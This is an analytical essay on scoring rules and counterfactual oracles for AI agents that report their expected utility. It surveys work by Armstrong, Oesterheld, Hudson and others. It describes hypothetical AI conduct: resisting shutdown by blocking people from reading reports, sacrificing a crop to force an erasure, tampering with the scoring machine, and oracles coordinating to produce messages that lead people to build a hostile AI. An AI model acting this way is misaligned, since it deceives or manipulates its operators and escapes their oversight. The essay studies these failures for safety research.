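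Armstrong said that squared error works "by coincidence", and warned that if the AI can affect u other than through its report, it will choose actions that make u less variable, regardless of how they change its expected value. With 2qu − q² instead, the same AI would report correctly and also raise the expected value of u.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* finds the same fault in the Brier score, a common score for probabilities. In their example, an expert recommends an action and then predicts its outcome. If the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25. If a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome, an honest forecast scores 1, so the expert recommends the bad action.

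The logarithmic score also favours predictability. Its convex function is lowest at one half, so an agent that will learn nothing more before it reports prefers an expected utility of 0.2 to one of 0.7. Such an agent would improve the crop only if its expected utility was already high or if the improvement could raise that utility far enough.

Armstrong mentions several convex functions that could replace q², including q⁴, exp(q), 1/q, −log(q) and exp(−q). All of them elicit the correct number, but the last three decrease as q rises, so an acting agent scored by one of them would work against u. Under exp(−q), a plan certain to yield a utility of 0.9 scores about 0.41, while a dead greenhouse scores 1. Under 1/q and −log(q), the agent's score from certain failure has no upper limit, because it can print a number as close to 0 as it likes.

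The agent's score has the general form f(q) + f'(q)(u − q). Once the agent has reported q, the only part of the score that can still change is f'(q) × u. The agent therefore raises u if f'(q) is positive and lowers it if f'(q) is negative. To prevent the agent from lowering u, designers need an f that increases over the whole range of possible reports, as well as being strictly convex.

The quadratic score meets this condition only because Armstrong assumes that u is never negative. If the operators had scaled u to run from −1 to 1, an agent choosing between guaranteed utilities of 0.5 and −0.9 would score 0.25 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so it would choose the second. Even on the usual scale, the slope is zero at q = 0, so an agent that prints 0 after a hard frost gains nothing from this score if it later finds a way to save some of the plants. In the full design, only the residual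 term would give it a reason to try to save them.

### Adding a multiple of u

The operators can reduce the distortion by adding cu to the score, where c is a positive constant. If nobody reads the agent's report, it has no effect on this term, so the best report is still Q. The convex function becomes q² + cq, which curves less relative to its slope. The figures below are calculated from this formula.

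In Armstrong's example, option A is now worth 1 + c and option C is worth 1.92 + 0.96c. The agent chooses A once 0.04c exceeds 0.92, or when c is above 23. It still ranks C above B until c reaches about 48, so its ranking of all three options matches the ranking by expected u only above that value. If u ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, the threshold for choosing A would be 11.5.

With u between 0 and 1, the agent will give up at most 1/(4(1 + c)) units of expected utility for information or for a gamble. Without the extra term, this limit is the quarter of a unit found above. It falls to 0.01 when c is 24 but never reaches zero.

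Adding cu has the same effect on the agent's choices as measuring u from a lower starting point, because Q² + cQ differs from (Q + c/2)² only by a constant. The starting point doesn't affect a plain u-maximiser's decisions, but it does affect how much of the crop the reporting agent will risk to gain information. Operators who choose the scale for convenience are therefore also choosing that level of risk.

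A large c makes the full design more fragile, because the agent has more at stake in any erased message that leaks to its readers. The last column below keeps the earlier assumptions (an erasure probability of 1/1000, a residual weight of one in a million and a true value of 0.6) and adds that one in a thousand erased messages leaks.

| c | Most expected utility given up before the report | Largest reporting error with leaks |
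|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 99 | 0.0025 | 0.32 |

The extra term also makes the agent favour the erased case more heavily after its report, by about 25,000 to 1 instead of 1,200 to 1 when c is 24. It makes accuracy a smaller part of the total payoff, too. That wouldn't affect a perfect maximiser, but a system that maximises only roughly would have less reason to get the number right.

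This conflict is partly mathematical. For a small amount of information, the agent will give up expected utility equal to about half the variance of Q, multiplied by f''/f'. The bound on the error in reports that people read depends on the inverse ratio, |f'|/f'', so making one ratio small makes the other large. For example, e^(20q) keeps that error small, but if an acting agent would learn the result before reporting, it would trade a certain utility of 0.6 for a 1-in-2,900 chance of a full crop and otherwise nothing. To the extent that erasure works, designers avoid this choice because they no longer need f to counteract readers' influence.

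### Asking for the best action and its value

An agent that picks a plan and reports its expected utility resembles a consultant who recommends an action and predicts how well it will go. Othman and Sandholm studied this kind of problem in 2010 for decisions with two possible outcomes, one good and one bad. The decision maker asks for each action's probability of success and takes the action with the highest reported probability. Only the prediction for that action can be checked against what happens, so no score can strictly reward honesty about the others. Othman and Sandholm showed that a suitable score can still make the consultant reveal the best action and its true probability of success.

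*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extended this to any number of outcomes and any rule for choosing actions. For a decision maker who takes the action with the highest expected utility, Chen and Kash derived the score 2Uu − U², where U is the expected utility implied by the expert's forecast for that action. Armstrong's boxed design, published about five years later, uses the same score. Chen and Kash claimed that the score also makes the expert reveal the probability of each outcome. This seems too strong when there are more than two outcomes, because the score depends on those probabilities only through U, and many different forecasts imply the same U.

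Later, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways to use an expert. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for every action has to choose at random, giving each action some chance, and so will sometimes take an action they know is bad. They can instead ask for a single recommendation and always follow it. The paper proved that a score can reliably elicit the decision maker's preferred action exactly when some convex function ranks the possible outcome distributions as the decision maker does. Expected utility meets this condition because it is linear in the probabilities, and linear functions are convex.

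The simplest such arrangement pays the expert a share of the profits. In their example, an investment in solar energy has a two-thirds chance of profit and one in wind has a two-fifths chance. An expert with a share of the profits recommends solar, but has no particular reason to report the two-thirds chance accurately. If u is 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss, the quadratic score gives an honest expert 0.44 for recommending solar and 0.16 for wind, so it elicits both the recommendation and an accurate probability.

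Oesterheld and Conitzer characterise all the scores that do this. Their theorem also allows for private evidence held by the decision maker. Without such evidence, and leaving aside edge cases, a score for a reported expected utility q and a realised utility u is proper if and only if it has the form

F(q) + g(q)(u − q),

where F is convex, g(q) is a slope of F at q, and g(q) is never negative. If g(q) is positive, the expert strictly prefers to recommend the best action. If F is also strictly convex, the expert strictly prefers to state its expected utility correctly. The quadratic score has F(q) = q² and g(q) = 2q, which is non-negative for every report between 0 and 1. Negative squared error fails because, beyond the terms allowed by the theorem, it includes −u². The function exp(−q) fails because its slope is negative.

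Oesterheld and Conitzer also give an interpretation in terms of shares. Suppose each share pays the expert one unit of money per unit of utility, and the price rises as the expert buys more. Under the quadratic score, reporting q amounts to buying 2q shares for a total of q², with the last share costing q. An expert who expects a utility of 0.9 buys until the next share would cost more than 0.9, ending up with 1.8 shares for a total of 0.81. The number of shares reveals the expectation, and owning them gives the expert a reason to want the project to succeed. A decreasing f would let the expert sell shares short and profit from failure, which they rule out. Adding cu gives the expert c free shares at the start.

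The shares also explain Armstrong's option C. An agent that learns the result before it buys can buy four shares for 4 when they will pay 8, and none when they will pay nothing. Under option A, the agent buys two shares for 1, and they pay 2.

The agent's choice of the worst option for u doesn't contradict the theorem, even though the quadratic score is proper, because the theorem assumes an expert whose beliefs are already settled. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that their experts start with their beliefs and don't pay to improve them. The theorem describes an agent that chooses its plan and its number at the same moment. Such an agent does pick the plan with the highest expected u, as the ranking of A above B shows. Option C falls outside the theorem because the agent commits to the gamble first and forms the belief it reports afterwards.

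Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that a proper score can't strictly reward honesty about any feature of the recommended action's outcome except its expected utility. Suppose the greenhouse agent's score included a reward for correctly stating the chance of total failure. Two plans with the same expected utility could then earn different scores, so the agent might choose a plan that was slightly worse for the crop because it scored higher. Operators therefore can't use such a reward to learn the chance of total failure from an acting agent without giving it a reason to change its plan.

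The operators also can't make the score reward information according to its usefulness. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility must earn the same expected score, even if only one of them changes the decision. Suppose the greenhouse agent expects a utility of 0.6 and has time for one test before it reports. One test would reveal whether the crop will succeed or fail, without helping the agent to save it, and would raise the agent's average score to 0.6. The other would identify a better fertiliser and raise the expected utility to 0.7, for an average score of 0.49. The agent chooses the first test. If the operators add cu to the score, the agent chooses the fertiliser test when c is greater than 1.1.

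## What the design does not guarantee

### Interference with the message

The greenhouse agent will give up part of the crop for a seed test, because knowing more raises its average score. It would give up far more for an erasure. With Armstrong's numbers and a true value of 0.6, its expected payoff is about 0.00036. If the agent could make erasure certain, a plan with an expected utility of 0.02 would have a higher expected payoff of 0.02², or 0.0004. The agent would therefore let almost the whole crop die to get the erasure, and its printed report of 0.02 would still be honest.

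The residual term gives the agent a separate incentive to stop people from reading a message that has survived. Armstrong says that his design isn't safe. The agent would prevent the reading if doing so reduced u by only a trivial amount, and he adds that the harm to people need not be trivial. The reporting utility doesn't account for that harm unless u already does.

How hard the agent would try to avoid being shut down depends on when it acts. The agent prints 0.9 under the rule that shuts down any agent reporting more than 0.7, and u falls to 0.2 once the operators read the number. Before it sends the message, it would give up at most 0.0004 of expected utility in the erased case to prevent this drop, because the read case has so little weight. Once it knows that the message has survived, it would give up as much as 0.7. Operators can shorten the time it has to act on that knowledge by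 reading the message as soon as it arrives, but the agent can still prepare earlier if doing so barely reduces its expected utility.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a partial remedy, which they call the policy counterfactual. It makes the reward depend on whether the triggering event would have happened if the agent had always followed a fixed default policy, such as doing nothing. The definition uses Bayes' rule to infer from the actual history how the world probably started, then calculates the chance of the event from that start under the default policy. They prove that this counterfactual event is unriggable, so the agent cannot make it more likely. For example, if a sealed random draw decides the erasure, an agent that sets off the eraser by hand gains nothing, because the score still depends on the draw.

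For a reporting agent, this seems to replace one kind of interference with another. When the draw calls for an erasure, the agent now gets the full score whether or not the message is destroyed, so it has an incentive to let the message survive and influence its readers. The calculation also needs a model of the world good enough to work out what would have happened under the default policy.

A cruder repair is to subtract a constant from the score, which leaves the best report unchanged but makes each erasure worth less to the agent. If the constant is 0.36, an agent with a true value of 0.6 has almost no reason to care whether the erasure happens. An agent with a true value of 0.9 still gains 0.45 from an erasure, while one with a true value of 0.3 loses 0.27 and would try to prevent it. The operators can't choose the right constant without knowing the true value, which is what they need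 the agent to report, so they still need an eraser that the agent cannot reach.

### A world in which the report goes missing

Even with a perfectly secure eraser, the number describes a world where people expected a message and didn't get one. A commenter observed that such predictions become less accurate as people find them more useful, and gave a military example. If a country's defences depend on an oracle, the oracle will predict what the country's enemies would do if its messages suddenly stopped and those defences were in chaos.

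The same thing can happen slowly in a greenhouse. Suppose the expected utility would be 0.6 if nobody had ever built a reporting system. In the first season the operators ignore the reports, so the agent prints 0.6 and is right whether or not anyone reads it. Later they plan their staffing and orders around the number. The expected utility is then 0.8 when the number arrives and 0.5 when it doesn't, because their plans fail without it. The agent prints 0.5 every time, although the true figure is 0.8 in 999 cases out of 1,000.

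The error of 0.3 is the benefit of receiving the report plus the harm of missing it, so it grows as the operators depend more on the system. Although the agent has been honest throughout, its reports have fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 while the greenhouse has improved. An operator who watched only the trend would conclude that something was going wrong.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers other imaginary worlds an oracle could describe. The oracle could predict what would happen if it did not exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build an oracle and ask it the same question. If they couldn't build one, their world would be very different from ours. Predictions about it might still contain useful research on AI alignment, but they would be a poor guide to policy on when to deploy advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train an oracle on such a world, because no real question is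 ever resolved in it.

The same post makes a more practical suggestion, which is to fill the gap with a simpler system that gives fixed probabilities. Operators could adapt this to the erasure design by delivering a substitute number whenever the process destroys the real one. In the boxed greenhouse, where a report of q leads to an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.2q, the substitute might be last year's average of 0.35. The agent would then report 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.37. After people read that report, the true value would be 0.374, a gap of 0.004 instead of 0.06.

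This works only if the operators can't tell the substitute from a real report, so they will occasionally act on a poor number without knowing it. The choice of substitute also affects what the agent reports. Under the 0.7 shutdown rule, an honest agent would report 0.9 if the substitute were 0.5, but 0.2 if it were 0.8.

If the agent also acts, a gap between the two worlds does more damage than a misleading number would, because the agent plans mainly for the erased case.

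### Asking again

If one oracle's answer is erased, users will naturally want to ask another. Let F be the quantity they are asking about, and let E1 and E2 be the events that the answers from oracle 1 and oracle 2 are erased. The users want E(F|E1,E2), the expectation of F when nobody reads either answer. But oracle 1 is scored whenever E1 happens, so it reports E(F|E1). Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if oracle 1 expects the users to turn to oracle 2 after an erasure, its answer may assume that they have read oracle 2's answer.

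In the boxed greenhouse, suppose the operators consult oracle 2 only after losing oracle 1's answer. Oracle 2 earns its score only if the process destroys its answer too, so it reports 0.3. The operators nearly always read that report, which raises the expected utility to about 0.36, so oracle 1 reports 0.36. Each further oracle in reserve adds another step. The table ignores the small chance of losing two answers in a row.

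| Oracles the operators can consult | Oracle 1's report in the boxed greenhouse | Oracle 1's report under the 0.7 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.374 | 0.2 |

In the boxed greenhouse, adding oracles moves the reports toward 0.375, the self-consistent prediction, which makes them more accurate for their readers. Under the shutdown rule, the reports never converge, and the report for a healthy greenhouse depends on whether the number of oracles is odd or even.

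Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle after an erasure avoids these effects. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced their work, a commenter asked why the oracle shouldn't assume that all its future answers would also go unread, so that the user, whom Armstrong calls Alice, could ask as often as she liked. Armstrong replied that every answer would then describe a world in which Alice had asked n times and received nothing, which would probably make her behave in very frustrated ways. If one answer in a hundred is erased, five erasures in a row have a probability of one in ten billion. He thought it better to make erasures rarer than to let people ask again.

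The rule is probably hard to enforce. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, operators are likely to want answers to all their questions, and so to rephrase a lost question or break it into parts. A related question can also reveal the missing answer. For example, operators who have lost the agent's expected utility might ask a different system how many kilograms of tomatoes to expect, without thinking of this as the same question. If they are training the oracle on its erased answers, it then learns from outcomes that a prediction has influenced.

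### Independent users

The rule does not help when different people own the systems. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers on the assumption that nobody will read its own prediction but people will read the other company's. The two predictions are in equilibrium only if they are self-consistent, so the oracles can jointly produce the kind of prediction that erasure was supposed to prevent, even though each ignores its own influence.

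The protection can fail almost completely when more than one system makes the forecast. Suppose two firms' systems both forecast the boxed greenhouse, their messages are erased independently, and the operators rely on whichever number they receive. When one system's message is erased, the operators still read the other's 99 times in 100. If both systems report q, then q = 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.2q, which gives 0.374, whereas a single system would have reported 0.3. With many forecasters, losing one message changes almost nothing, so the erased case is practically the same as the read case.

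A commenter who raised this problem attributed it to a lack of coordination, since the firms don't use the same random number generator in the same way. If one random draw erased every firm's message at once, both systems in the example would report 0.3. Scoring only the occasions when independent draws erased every firm's message would also work, but these would occur one time in 10,000 with two firms and one time in 10^20 with ten.

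Shared erasures would require competitors to agree on a list of all relevant systems and to lose all their forecasts at the same moment. It is also unclear which systems belong on the list. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that existing trading software and even ordinary human forecasters can make self-fulfilling predictions. The post concludes that full protection would require oracles to predict a world where oracles cannot exist, which nobody knows how to train them to do.

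### Coordination without causal contact

In all these examples, one system affects another through what people read. A stranger argument concerns systems that never communicate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Oesterheld describes the view of some decision theorists that a player facing a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality.

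Armstrong applied the idea to two counterfactual oracles with independent erasures. Each can send an honest message or a harmful one that leads its readers to create a powerful hostile AI. That AI would then arrange the world so that the *other* oracle's harmful message earned the highest possible score. Oracle 1 cares only about the cases where its own message is erased. If each message is erased one time in a hundred, people read oracle 2's message in 99% of those cases. If both oracles send harmful messages, oracle 1's expected score in those cases might rise from 0.36 to about 0.99. Its own message does harm only when people read it, and oracle 1 doesn't care about those cases. So although erasure removes an oracle's motive to manipulate people for its own benefit, the oracle loses almost nothing by manipulating them for another oracle's benefit.

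Whether the oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Oracle 1's message doesn't cause oracle 2's, so a causal agent has no reason to send a harmful message in the hope of getting one in return. Other theories also consider the correlation between similar agents' choices. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a version in which the oracle treats its own choice as evidence. If it finds itself sending a harmful message, it becomes more confident that similar oracles have already done so and that one of them is about to free it.

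Two causal oracles will not make such a bargain. But Armstrong showed that operators who make their own oracle causal are still at risk from other people's oracles. Suppose oracle 2 commits to sending the harmful message, and oracle 1 knows this from reading oracle 2's code. The resulting hostile AI will reward oracle 1 only for sending a harmful message too, so oracle 1 now has a purely causal reason to send one. Building only one oracle doesn't solve the problem if that oracle isn't sure it is the only one.

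Training gives little control over which decision theory an oracle uses. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* expresses the hope that causal reasoning will be the default result, but notes that an oracle with a different decision theory could behave identically on all the training examples and differently afterwards.

### Bargains with later systems

Another version of the argument needs only one oracle, which can be causal. Suppose it predicts a quantity two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take over after one day. In the erased case, the hostile AI can make the quantity match the oracle's prediction in exchange for a message that would have led people to build a hostile AI sooner if they had read it. The oracle predicts whatever will earn the best score. The hostile AI has to do the unusual reasoning, because it gives something up in its own world to gain something in a world where the random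 draw came out differently.

If an earlier oracle's prediction covers the time when this sooner AI would appear, the same bargain can repeat one step further back. The commenter who raised the problem feared that a chain of overlapping predictions could carry harmful messages back from decades in the future.

Armstrong thought this was a hard problem with no clean solution, but he suggested several ways to reduce the risk. The score could count only if the process erased the messages of every oracle running during the prediction period, although someone would have to identify all those oracles. Predictions could cover only a few minutes, which would leave a hostile AI very little time to take over and reward anyone. Setting a date that no prediction could cross would break the chain for all earlier oracles. The last two measures suit share price forecasts better than reports of expected utility,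 because the greenhouse agent can't be scored until the harvest.

Armstrong also proposed a barrier to such bargains in general. *Acausal trade barriers* introduces the problem with two AIs that have no causal contact, one valuing paperclips and the other staples. The proposed barrier rewards an agent only for the extra utility that results from a random event switching it on. A distant partner can't observe that event, so it offers the same bargain whether or not the agent is switched on, and the agent isn't rewarded for the benefit. Armstrong conceded that this barrier fails for oracles, because a later hostile AI probably can see what they did.

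His answer to the two-oracle problem was an agent that rejects every bargain by reasoning in two steps. It first works out what everyone else would do if it, and everything that reasons like it, sent a harmless default message. It then treats their behaviour as fixed and chooses its own best message. If oracle 1 sends the default, oracle 2 has no reason to send a harmful message, so it sends an honest one. Oracle 1's best response to that is also an honest message.

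Armstrong himself described the method's drawbacks. Other agents respond to the message the oracle actually sends, so its assumptions about them can be wrong. A rival can pretend that it will always send a harmful message, and the oracle has to recognise the pretence. The oracle would also prefer to build a successor that reasons differently, so its designers would have to keep the method in place despite that preference.

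The expected-utility design has an advantage here over a general oracle because it needs only one short number. Armstrong noted that the danger depends partly on how many significant figures the message contains. If the operators allow only two decimal places, the agent has 101 possible messages, and rounding lowers its expected score by at most 0.000025 when an erasure occurs. The full design guarantees accuracy only to about 0.03, so the operators lose little by dropping the later digits. Any one of 101 numbers seems unlikely to persuade them to build a dangerous AI. But weekly reports for a year would carry about 350 bits, enough for a short piece of text.

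The argument also requires very capable systems that can predict one another well. Armstrong wrote that superrational oracles would not automatically try to create hostile AIs, and that whether they did would depend on their incentives and on people's precautions. The commenter who had raised the chain problem concluded that nobody should use such oracles, but agreed when another participant called this too categorical because they might still be the best option in some circumstances. For a greenhouse agent that prints two digits once a season, the missing-message problem is much more likely to cause trouble.

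### Unknown goals

The score depends on the actual value of u, so the designers must be able to write u down and measure it. The design can therefore reveal how well an agent expects to do at a goal people gave it, but not a goal they don't know about. Operators who suspect that an agent has a hidden aim cannot ask for its expected value, because they don't know what to score the answer against.

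A reader of *Oracle paper* asked whether Armstrong was assuming that the AI would cooperate. "We hand the Oracle its utility," he answered, so in theory its designers can make it care about only one question at a time. This is a fair reply for an agent whose designers write its utility function directly, but developers of trained systems set a training signal and then see what kind of system emerges. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (by Wei Dai) lists this among the problems that erasure leaves unsolved, and objects that it seems wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as safe.

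The discussion below Dai's post shows how difficult the intended goal is to specify. Alex Turner pointed out that a system might tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. Christiano replied that ordinary training wouldn't favour tampering as such, and that the problem was whether training produced the intended goal. Dai then distinguished a system whose goal is to give an answer close to the truth from one whose goal is to have the machine record a good score. The two behave identically in training as long as neither tampers with anything.

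Dai soon realized that even the system whose goal is an accurate answer could be dangerous, since it might change the outcome to match its answer. Designers would need a system that tried to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it did. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent. An agent that also acts needs an even more complicated goal, because it must influence the crop while ignoring the effects of its message.

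A small error in the goal can ruin the report. Suppose training produces Armstrong's reporting utility plus a stray aim v, which also runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of k. In the read case, the agent can gain up to about k by reporting a number that leads people to further v. An error of d in the report lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.001 × d². If k is one in 100,000, the report could be off by 0.1. If k is one in a thousand, it could be off by almost 1, which is the whole scale. The designers would therefore have to keep the weight of any stray aim almost as small as the residual weight, and nobody can measure such weights in a trained system.

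### What 0.9 means

An honest agent can still be wrong. If a new pest has reached the greenhouse and the agent doesn't know about it, the agent will report 0.9 when a better-informed forecaster would say 0.4. The score gives the agent a reason to seek information before reporting, but this doesn't help when it has no way to learn the relevant facts.

Checking the agent's accuracy is also slow. Reports that people have read are a poor test, because the agent's number applies to the case where the report is erased, and the operators have seen only what happened after it was read. With one season a year, one report a season and one erasure in a thousand, a single greenhouse provides a usable comparison about once in a thousand years. A company with 10,000 greenhouses would get about ten a season. A machine would have to make the comparison and publish only a summary, since the design requires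 that people never recover an erased message in time to act on it.

Operators also can't tell from the number how the agent will achieve its result. The agent could report 0.9 for a safe plan that yields nine-tenths of a full crop's value, or for a gamble with a 90% chance of a full crop and a 10% chance of losing everything. If u depends on the reading of a weighing machine, the agent could also report 0.9 for a plan to interfere with the machine. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) argues that how an AI interprets and achieves a goal matters as much as whether it achieves it. The article mentions an experiment in which AI systems under pressure used tools they had explicitly been told not to use. If u didn't account for the forbidden tools, using them wouldn't lower the reported expected utility.

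The operators can investigate if the agent reports a surprisingly high expected utility, but adding scored questions about the plan is risky. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that rewarding an acting agent for honesty about any feature of the outcome other than expected utility can change which plan it prefers.

People may also dislike an outcome that scores well. If u counts only tomatoes, a plan that takes the neighbours' water might raise the agent's reported expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9. The report would be honest, but the neighbours would be worse off.

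Depending on the scale the designers choose, the report may be too imprecise to distinguish a good ordinary result from a bad one. Suppose they set 0 at the worst disaster the agent could cause and 1 at the greatest benefit it could bring, and everything from a lost crop to a full one falls between 0.50 and 0.52. An error of 0.03, which the full design allows, is larger than that whole range. The designers could instead set 0 at a lost crop and 1 at a full one, which would make the report much easier to read. But utility cannot go below 0, so the agent would treat a lost crop and a flooded town as equally bad, and its report would not distinguish between them.

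## Other designs for honest reports

Armstrong's agent has a reason to be honest because nobody reads the reports it is scored on. Four other designs let people read every report and rely instead on different rewards, rival forecasters or a shorter list of possible messages.

### Deducting the expert's stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an expert who cares about the decision her forecast will influence. In the paper's example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

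Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 0.4, the kickback is worth 0.1, and the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.3. Under the quadratic score, with u equal to 1 if it rains, an honest report has an expected score of 0.09. A report just above 0.4 has an expected score of only 0.08, but the kickback raises the total to 0.18, so she exaggerates. If the mayor deducts 0.1 from the forecaster's pay whenever the hall is rented, exaggerating earns her only 0.08, and she does better by reporting 0.3.

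Boutilier proved that a payment makes honesty optimal exactly when it equals a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision taken. The mayor could pay the forecaster 0.1 if the park is chosen and nothing if the hall is chosen. She would then end up with 0.1 either way, so she would have no reason to lie, but also no reason to be exact.

The mayor can promise to deduct the forecaster's stake in whichever decision she eventually makes, so the forecaster doesn't need to know her threshold. But the mayor has to know the stakes. If she knows each stake only to within an interval of width δ, the forecaster can gain up to 2δ by lying, or up to δ if the mayor always deducts the midpoint. Under the quadratic score, an error of d loses the forecaster d², so in the second case the forecaster's report could be off by as much as √δ, which is 0.1 when δ is 0.01. To match the maximum error of 0.03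 that Armstrong's design guarantees for an acting agent, the mayor would need a δ of about 0.001.

A lie harms the mayor only if it changes her decision, so Boutilier suggests penalising errors more heavily near the threshold. For instance, the mayor could add a side bet that pays the forecaster u − 0.4 whenever he reports more than 0.4, which loses him money on average if the true probability is below 0.4. Without the bet, with δ at 0.01 and midpoint deductions, a forecaster who believed the probability was anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4 might report more than 0.4. With it, only a forecaster who believed the probability was at least 0.39 would do so, and at that probability it hardly matters to the mayor which place she picks.

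Compensation works poorly for an agent that reports its own expected utility. Boutilier assumes that the mayor's choice doesn't affect the weather, but shutting down the greenhouse agent changes the crop it is forecasting. The agent's stake is also u itself, so if the operators deducted u, the agent would care only about its score. It would still understate its prospects under the shutdown rule.

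### Making predictors compete

Hudson considers operators who ask for a separate forecast for each available action and take the action with the best forecast. Suppose the first action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If a single predictor scored by the logarithmic rule reports honestly, the operators take the first action and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, they take the second, and its expected score rises to −0.56 because the second action's outcome is easier to predict.

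Hudson gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of its rivals. If two predictors both forecast the second action correctly, each scores −0.56 and the difference is zero. The difference is also zero if both forecast the first action correctly, so neither gains by steering the operators towards the more predictable action. Lying also lowers a predictor's expected result. If one predictor claims 0.2 for the first action and the other reports 0.5, operators who go by the most favourable forecast for each action still choose the first, and the liar's expected score is 0.22 lower than its rival's.

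Hudson proves that with two or more predictors and this way of choosing, the operators take their preferred action in every equilibrium and every predictor is honest about that action. If the operators instead average the forecasts and rank gambles consistently, the result holds for two predictors, and for more if all but one of them can act together to correct a bad forecast. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum if it treats all predictors, actions and outcomes alike.

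In these results, honesty isn't strictly best for actions that the operators reject. Operators who want honest forecasts for those actions too can choose at random among the actions they find acceptable, with no chance of choosing a disastrous one. Alternatively, they could always choose an action on which the predictors disagree. This would make honesty strictly best for every action, but the smallest error by one predictor could then decide what the operators do.

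Unlike decision scoring rules, this design doesn't require the operators to write down a utility function. But they need a list of actions detailed enough to cover every way a forecast could influence the outcome. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. The forecast for one restaurant may still affect what he orders there, and so how much he enjoys it. A longer list can still be practical, because the operators can split it in half, use the forecasts to choose a half, and repeat.

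The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose one greenhouse plan has a 0.5 chance of success. Predictor A knows this, but predictor B believes the chance is 0.3. Both know that a second plan has a 0.6 chance. If A is honest, the operators choose the second plan and A scores no better than B. If A claims 0.61 for the first plan, the operators choose that one instead. A's report is then off by 0.11 and B's by 0.2, so under squared error A expects to beat B by 0.028, while the operators end up with a worse plan.

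An agent reporting on its own plans would probably have this kind of advantage over any rival. Competition also changes only the reward for accuracy, so an agent that wants a high u still has a reason to influence its readers.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities, and the decision maker usually chose actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the predictors learn during training how their forecasts affected that choice. Without competition, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the predictors became good at forecasting the actions they had steered the decision maker towards. With competition, accuracy and the decision maker's utility both kept improving.

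In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network undid manipulation that the network had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate. This is encouraging, but two predictions from one network are probably based on much more similar information than predictions from an agent and an outside forecaster would be.

### A short list of answers

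Besides the counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a second safe oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle. It can choose only from a list of answers that its users believe to be harmless, such as "yes" and "no". The users read every answer, and the oracle's reward can depend on anything that happens afterwards. For example, they might ask which company's shares will do best next week, and give a reward of 1 if the oracle names the best performer, 0 if it names the worst, and a value in between if it names any other.

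The oracle still has an incentive to influence people, but the list removes the messages that could persuade them to release it. The users must therefore know which messages are dangerous, or at least how short a message must be to be safe.

A harmless answer can still shape the outcome. Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle said nothing, and naming a company attracts buyers who add half a percentage point to its gain. Only the first company's shares can then rise the most, so the oracle names it. If buyers add 2 points, naming the second company raises its gain to 6%, so the oracle can earn the full reward by naming either of the first two. If they add 5 points, naming the third company makes its shares rise the most.

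Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or leaves a blank. The share question meets this condition when buyers add half a point but not when they add 2. When the condition holds, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, and nobody has to erase any answers. But the users need to know how strongly people will react.

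A coarse list of allowed reports can help with this. In the boxed greenhouse, where the operators' reaction has a slope of 0.2, an agent that may report only multiples of 0.1 still prints 0.5 if the operators score every report. If the slope were below about 0.07, the agent would round to 0.3, the expected utility when no report arrives. How small the slope must be depends on that expected utility. If it were 0.34, a slope of 0.015 would be enough to raise the report to 0.4.

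The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers. Two oracles could do the same. If users think any 5-bit message is safe but want to choose among 1,024 answers, they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the oracles could jointly produce a harmful 10-bit message.

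With this design, the users don't need to define success precisely in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking the oracle which research project to fund, then funding its choice along with another project picked at random. The users can reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is subjective.

### Grading the report separately

Developers of language models have tried rewarding honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that answers a user and then, on request, produces a "confession". The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to adjust a model's behaviour, a separate grading model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score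 never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

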